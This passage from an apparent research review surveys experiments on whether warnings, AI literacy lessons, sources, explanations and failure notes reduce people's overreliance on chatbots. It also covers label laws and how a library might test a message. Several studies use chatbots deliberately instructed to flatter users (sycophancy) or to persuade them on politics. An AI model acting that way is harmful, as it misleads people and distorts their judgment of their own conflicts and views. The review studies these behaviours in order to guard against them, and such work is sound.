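The study is weak evidence that disclaimers suggest honesty. Its 52 respondents, most of them with a master's degree, read short prepared paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI instead of using a chatbot. The idea comes from their written comments, and Todkar does not report how many people held it. Respondents also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 3.40 for paragraphs with a bold disclaimer and 3.12 for paragraphs with no disclaimer, so people reported moderate influence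 from a notice they had not seen. Researchers therefore can't learn much from these ratings about where to put a disclaimer. Todkar found no significant effect of placement.

### Labels on a chatbot that always agrees

Sycophancy is a harder test for warnings, because the person has to discount something pleasant. In June 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner, and the other three saw one above the chat throughout. The first banner said "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third added a sentence to that warning about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

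The figures below are differences from the group with no banner, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | AI, not human | May agree when you are wrong | Same, with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No clear effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Seeing the chatbot as objective | No clear effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
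| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The explicit labels clearly changed what people thought of the chatbot, but none of the figures in the last two rows is statistically significant.

The contrast is less sharp than that sounds, because the labels lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right by nearly as much, 0.08 or 0.09. Before the experiment, the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. For three of the four results on influence from the explicit labels, the margin of error includes improvements larger than 0.15. The labels may therefore have a small benefit, though the data rule out a large one.

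The chatbot may also have influenced people too little for a label to make much difference. Many people in a quarrel already believe they were right, and a label could at most cancel what the chatbot's approval added to that belief. Nobody knows how much it added, because neither this experiment nor the earlier ones by Cheng and colleagues included a neutral chatbot.

Every chatbot in the experiment was sycophantic, so the results can't show how the labels would affect someone whose chatbot agreed with her for good reason.

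Marvel and Ju obtained a similar result in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026). They warned people about sycophancy to protect them from it, an approach psychologists call inoculation. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the warnings did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions.

### Warnings about persuasion

The best result for warnings comes from experiments with chatbots that argue with people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which a chatbot tried to change participants' views on housing policy or on one of 15 other political questions. The chatbot argued against each person's starting position, or in a randomly chosen direction if the person was near the middle. Some participants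 first read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

The warning cut the chatbot's effect on people's views by about 48% (margin of error 37% to 60%). In absolute terms, the reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and a little over three in the second. General trust in AI did not fall measurably.

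Spearing and colleagues found the reverse in an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues summarise. A warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation. A warning can therefore change either trust or influence without changing the other, so a study that measures only one can miss its effect.

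All the chatbots in Orchinik and Rand's experiments were trying to manipulate people, so any resistance counted as a success. By contrast, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who each held a misconception about economic policy, which ChatGPT tried to correct over three rounds of conversation. A short message saying that the chatbot was politically biased made it 28% less persuasive, so the warning helped preserve the misconceptions.

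Suppose a warning halves the influence of everything a chatbot argues, and one argument in ten is misleading. The warning then does more good than harm only if being misled is more than nine times as bad as missing a correction. A warning that made people resist only the misleading arguments would not have this drawback, but neither experiment tested whether people could tell misleading arguments from sound ones.

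### Why warnings are often weak

A warning may be too general to be useful. The two most general warnings in these experiments, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" and "This chatbot is AI, not human", had no detectable effect, while those that named a particular failure at least changed what people thought. Further detail added little. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, telling some participants exactly which view the chatbot would push worked no better than the general warning. Adding the harms to the sycophancy label did not make it more effective either. Zhou and colleagues did find that health-specific content had an extra effect, but only on trust.

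Another possibility is that warnings raise doubts without telling people what to do about them. Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 127 papers which found that frightening messages worked better when they also explained how to respond. Participants' vague promises to verify fit this explanation, as does the lack of any rise in confidence. It could also explain why the persuasion warning did well without giving instructions, since the obvious response is to give the chatbot's arguments less weight, whereas someone who doubts an answer about a medicine still needs to get an answer from somewhere. The idea is plausible but untested, because none of these experiments compared the same warning with and without an instruction.

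People stop noticing a message they see all the time, and this habituation probably weakens the disclaimers on real products. It can't explain why the sycophancy labels failed to reduce influence, because participants were seeing them for the first time. But it is a reason to expect every warning described here to be less effective after a month of daily use than it was in the experiment.

People may also accept that a warning is true but assume it applies to someone else. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants was not worried about their own risk but did "have concern for others". Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this could have made their labels less effective. If this were the main obstacle, though, a warning addressed to the reader should have worked better than a general one. Orchinik and Rand's specific warning stated that "the AI was instructed to persuade you", and it made no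 difference.

The last explanation is that a sycophantic chatbot influences people through their feelings, which a factual label does not change. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt just as understood, validated and cared for with the explicit labels as without them. The researchers also cite evidence that flattery from other people still works on those who recognise it as insincere. This is the best supported of the explanations for sycophancy, although nobody has shown that reducing the feeling of being understood would reduce the influence. The explanation does not extend to emotion in general. Half of the chatbots in Orchinik and Rand's housing experiment used emotional appeals and half used facts, and the warning's effect did not vary significantly across strategies and topics.

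The results also fit a simpler pattern, in which warnings had most effect when they gave people a reason to keep believing what they already believed. Orchinik and Rand's participants were mostly hearing arguments against their own views, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's were hearing that they were wrong about the economy. In both cases, a warning let them discount the challenge. To heed a warning about sycophancy, people have to doubt a conclusion that suits them, which is harder. Different teams ran these experiments with different warnings and outcomes, so the pattern could be a coincidence. Researchers could test it by giving the same warning to people whose chatbot agrees with them and people whose chatbot does not.

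### Laws that require labels

Ibrahim and colleagues report that recent legislative proposals on the social use of AI focus on telling people that a chatbot is AI. They cite California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, and New York's S9051B, on features of AI companions considered unsafe for minors. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act partly relies on the same idea, requiring companies to inform users and make AI-generated content identifiable.

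The label "This chatbot is AI, not human" was the only one in the experiment that had no effect. The participants had signed up for a study and presumably already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The result is a good reason not to expect such a label to protect people who already know, but it has little bearing on people who have mistaken a chatbot for a person. Those people have a right to be told, whether or not it changes what they do. The participants were also adults, while some of the proposals are mainly meant to protect children.

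The evidence for a label about persuasion is better, but a law requiring one would be hard to enforce in the cases that matter most, because a campaign that secretly instructs a chatbot to change voters' minds is unlikely to disclose it. Schools or election authorities could instead give people Orchinik and Rand's general warning without the cooperation of whoever runs the chatbot. The warning's effect would have to last longer than a single conversation, which nobody has tested.

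Companies have an incentive to post disclaimers, which may seem to shift responsibility to the user. Blanchard and colleagues argue that this protection is limited, citing *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. They also point out that the same companies advertise their products, and advertising can undo the doubt a disclaimer raises. Regulators can penalize unsupported advertising claims, as the US Federal Trade Commission did when it imposed a $193,000 penalty on DoNotPay for marketing its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence.

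Changing the model is probably the most promising way to reduce sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training chatbots to present several points of view, or to ask questions before they take the user's side. A regulator could test for sycophancy without studying users, for example by giving a chatbot both sides of the same quarrel in separate chats and counting how often it tells both people they were right. A law that only required a label would not stop the chatbot from doing this.

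## Training, sources and cues that prompt checking

People who read a warning to be careful still have to work out how. Other measures teach people how chatbots work, give them something to check an answer against, or change how the answer appears on the screen. Any of these could make people accept fewer answers of every kind, so whether people still accept right answers matters as much as whether they reject wrong ones.

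### Short texts and longer lessons

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. One group spent about four minutes reading a text that explained how ChatGPT predicts the next token, showed screenshots of its errors and gave tips for using it. The other group read only a brief introduction to ChatGPT. Everyone then saw eight maths puzzles, each with an answer ChatGPT had given, and decided whether to use that answer. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

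| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Average mistakes out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief introduction | 55.9% | 19.1% | 3.0 |
| Lesson | 48.7% | 36.8% | 3.4 |

The drop in wrong answers accepted could easily be chance, but the rise in right answers rejected probably isn't (p = .025). Still, the data don't support a conclusion as definite as the paper's title, because with so few students, the lesson could have cut acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 27 percentage points or raised it by as much as 13. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which short texts about other AI systems did reduce overreliance.

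When these students rejected a wrong answer, they did little better than chance at finding the right one. They chose it from the four other options 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so slowing people down may have the same drawback as the lesson.

In a study by Peters and Scharlau, participants classified images with advice from an AI system that became less accurate as the experiment went on. According to TRR 318, the German research centre that includes their project, urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

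A longer lesson with practice had more encouraging results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned how models produce text and why they make mistakes. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

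Pupils from the workshop used 51.5% of the incomplete prompts unchanged, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they used one, they were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question (59.2% against 27.9%). They accepted nearly as many of the complete prompts as the other group (74.4% against 79.2%), so they had not clearly become more suspicious of prompts in general. Their final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the other group.

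Which classes attended the workshop depended on the school's timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Also, 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test. Nobody knows whether the new habits lasted more than two days. The workshop also taught pupils to ask better questions, which would help someone who forgets to mention a medicine, but it did not cover checking facts against outside sources.

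People learn faster from practice when they find out whether they were right. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who saw the correct answers adjusted to a good or bad assistant within a few rounds. The researchers note that such feedback often comes late in real life, as with financial or career advice. A course could supply it by using questions with known answers. However, these participants only had to learn whether to trust a particular assistant, which is easier than learning which answers to doubt from a chatbot that is usually right.

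### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Most chatbot users will never take a course, but developers can change what appears with every answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested two additions, explanations and clickable sources, on 308 US adults. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half of the time. The last two columns below, calculated from the results, show how often people would answer correctly with an assistant that is right 50% or 90% of the time, if they accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment.

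| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct if assistant is right 50% of the time | Correct if assistant is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as a good cue should. Without explanations or sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

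Sources alone gave the best results with Theta, but adding an explanation would give better results with an assistant that is right more than about 57% of the time, as most chatbots are on everyday questions. Sources alone might still be safer for a drug dose, where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the answer was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of that difference may be because more careful people open links. Even people who opened a source accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the pages were real and mostly accurate. They may not have found the relevant sentence, or may not have looked for it.

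Links also made answers seem more credible to some participants, and 29 people said they had rejected answers for lacking links. Judging answers this way could mislead people who use real chatbots, which sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims.

Readers can spot some errors without opening a source. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the model wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred naturally and on only three questions, so other features of those questions could explain part of the difference.

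### Disclaimers, highlighting and indirect answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered questions on their own, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Two questions came from the logic section of the US law school admission test, and two asked how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Some people saw the advice with a reminder to verify it, others saw it with highlights on words the model had given a low probability, and others saw the reasoning without the final answer.

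The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, a person counts as following advice if they moved more than halfway towards it, and advice counts as good if it would have improved their estimate.

| Form of advice | Logic: followed right advice | Logic: followed wrong advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
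| Plain | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Indirect answer | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the logic questions, highlighting and indirect answers mostly made participants less likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice (p = .04), and it did not do so for the jars. Bo and colleagues made 36 comparisons of this kind, so a single result this close to the 5% threshold is weak evidence. Participants also could not look anything up, so the reminder could only make them think harder.

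Indirect answers, which left people to do the last step of the arithmetic themselves, worked worst in the jar task. People who got them followed good and bad advice equally often, and spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people who saw it in plain form. Making an answer harder to use can therefore slow people down without helping them judge it.

Other ways of making people stop and think have also had modest effects. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several such prompts in AI-assisted writing. People were least likely to reject sound work when they had to examine the AI's assumptions and most likely when they had no prompt, but these differences were not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons.

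### Telling people where a system fails

A more direct approach is to tell people which answers are likely to be wrong. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) had 225 people identify fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or name birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI system's suggestions, and some also saw a note whenever an item was of a type the system handled badly. One note was "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The researchers simulated the AI to control its error rate.

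On reviews and birds, people with both the AI and the notes did better than people working alone. They did not do better on satellite images, where people alone were already about 90% accurate. Overall, they did not do significantly better than people who had the AI without notes, so it is uncertain how much the notes contributed. The clearest benefit came with two similar woodpeckers, where people with notes corrected the AI's wrong labels, which people without notes tended to accept.

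The notes did not help people judge the flagged reviews, probably because most people cannot spot a fake review themselves. Yet if an AI is right only 20% of the time about whether a review is real, people would be right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer. Telling people that an answer is doubtful may not help much unless they also know what to do about it.

Chatbots are also a harder case than these systems. A bird classifier has a short list of known weaknesses, and the software can detect when one applies. A chatbot takes questions on any subject, so people would often have to remember its weaknesses and recognise for themselves when one applied.

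### What the 2026 review concluded

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed many of these experiments and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. They found better evidence for the effects of sources and of noticeable contradictions, and described information about where a system fails as promising but little tested. They also credited the notes in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment with improvements in all three tasks, which overstates the results.

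The review describes the studies one by one without pooling their results, and the tasks and systems vary too much for a precise ranking. It classifies all 18 studies in its table as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. Few studies observed people using a real organisation's chatbot.

No study compared how people treated different kinds of content, which is the most important gap for anyone hoping to teach people about failure modes. In theory, someone who knows that chatbots invent citations will check a citation more carefully than a familiar fact. Researchers have tested this with only one kind of content at a time, such as medical questions, so they cannot tell whether people check the content that most needs it.

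### How to test one message

Suppose a university library wants to tell students, "Open the source before you act on a citation." The staff could first ask about a dozen students to read the message aloud, say what they think it means, and use it on a few answers. Some students might open the link and stop once they see that the page is on the right subject. Others might not know what to do if there is no link. The staff could then change the message to "Before you act on a citation, find the sentence in the source that supports it," and test it with a new group.

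These interviews can reveal misunderstandings but cannot show how often people will check. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, participants opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in their later online experiment, where nobody was watching.

The next step is a randomised test in which half of the students read the message and the other half read an equally long text about something else. Each student then sees one answer with a link and decides whether to act on it. Some answers are right, and others contain errors that the student could find by reading the linked page. The staff record whether each student doubted the answer, opened the source, found the relevant sentence and acted on the answer.

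If students normally accept 50% of wrong answers, and the library hopes to reduce this to 40%, the number needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which limits false alarms when the message has no effect. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point drop. The two products in the second bracket measure how much the answers vary by chance, and the 0.1 is the ten-point drop the library wants to detect.

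A message that prompts people to check sources may not reduce acceptance of wrong answers by as much as ten points. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a source were about 13 points less likely to accept a wrong answer. If a message raised the share of people who open sources from 25% to 60%, and opening a source caused the whole 13-point difference, acceptance would fall by only about 4.5 points. Detecting a drop from 50% to 45.5% takes about 1,900 people per group.

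The staff also need to know whether students start rejecting right answers. If students normally accept 80% of right answers, showing with the same confidence that the message hasn't lowered this rate by more than five percentage points takes about 1,000 more students per group. Ruling out a small harm can therefore take far more people than detecting a fairly large benefit.

The library needs fewer students if each one sees several answers. If each sees five wrong answers, and the correlation between one student's decisions is 0.3, it needs about 170 students per group instead of 385 (385 × (1 + 4 × 0.3) ÷ 5). But students who notice several errors in a row may become suspicious even without the message, so the staff should mix in plenty of right answers. They should also decide the smallest effect worth having before the test, as Ibrahim and colleagues did for their labels, so that they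 cannot lower their standard after a disappointing result.

### Why messages expire

Cabrera and colleagues note that updating a model can introduce new failures and make people's existing beliefs about it wrong. They suggest issuing new descriptions of the model's weaknesses with each update.

| Message | When it is likely to expire |
|---|---|
| "This chatbot gets one citation in five wrong" | At the next update, or when the user switches to another model |
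| "A link does not prove that the page supports the answer" | Not while models write their own account of what they retrieve |
| "The chatbot may not know facts you have left out" | Not soon, although products with memory may know more |

A message can also remain true but stop being good advice. As citations become more reliable, each check prevents fewer errors, so checking every citation may eventually waste more time than it saves, except when the stakes are high. People who write these messages should therefore specify when checking is worth the effort, and retest them when error rates change.

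Developers could help by publishing error rates that ordinary people can understand. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that a score of 85% on a standard test means little to an everyday user, and recommends simple summaries of how well a model is likely to perform.

### Whether developers should fix the models instead

Many people would object that users shouldn't have to check answers at all. Developers build the models and profit from them, and one improvement reaches every user. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, 100,000 of them are wrong, and people accept half of the wrong ones, or 50,000. Halving the chatbot's errors would prevent 25,000 of those acceptances. A message that cuts acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 40%, but reaches only one user in five, would prevent 2,000. Teaching users to check could also give developers an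 excuse to leave errors in place.

Cabrera and colleagues reply that known failures are often hard to fix. They cite interviews in which developers described fixing one problem only for the model to start failing elsewhere, and add that the right training data can be expensive or hard to find. People need to know about a weakness while developers work on it. This argument is fair but less persuasive for errors that developers already know how to reduce. For example, newer models that decline more questions give far fewer wrong answers.

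A stronger reply is that some errors depend on things only the user knows. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, the models working alone from the full scenarios did far better than people using the models. Developers can train a chatbot to ask about other medicines, but only the woman with the sore knee can tell it that she takes warfarin.

The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* held the airline responsible for information it should have checked, and the court in *Mata v. Avianca* did the same with the lawyers. Many chatbot users, such as a parent asking about a child's fever, have no professional duty to check the answer and may have no company to hold responsible if it is wrong.
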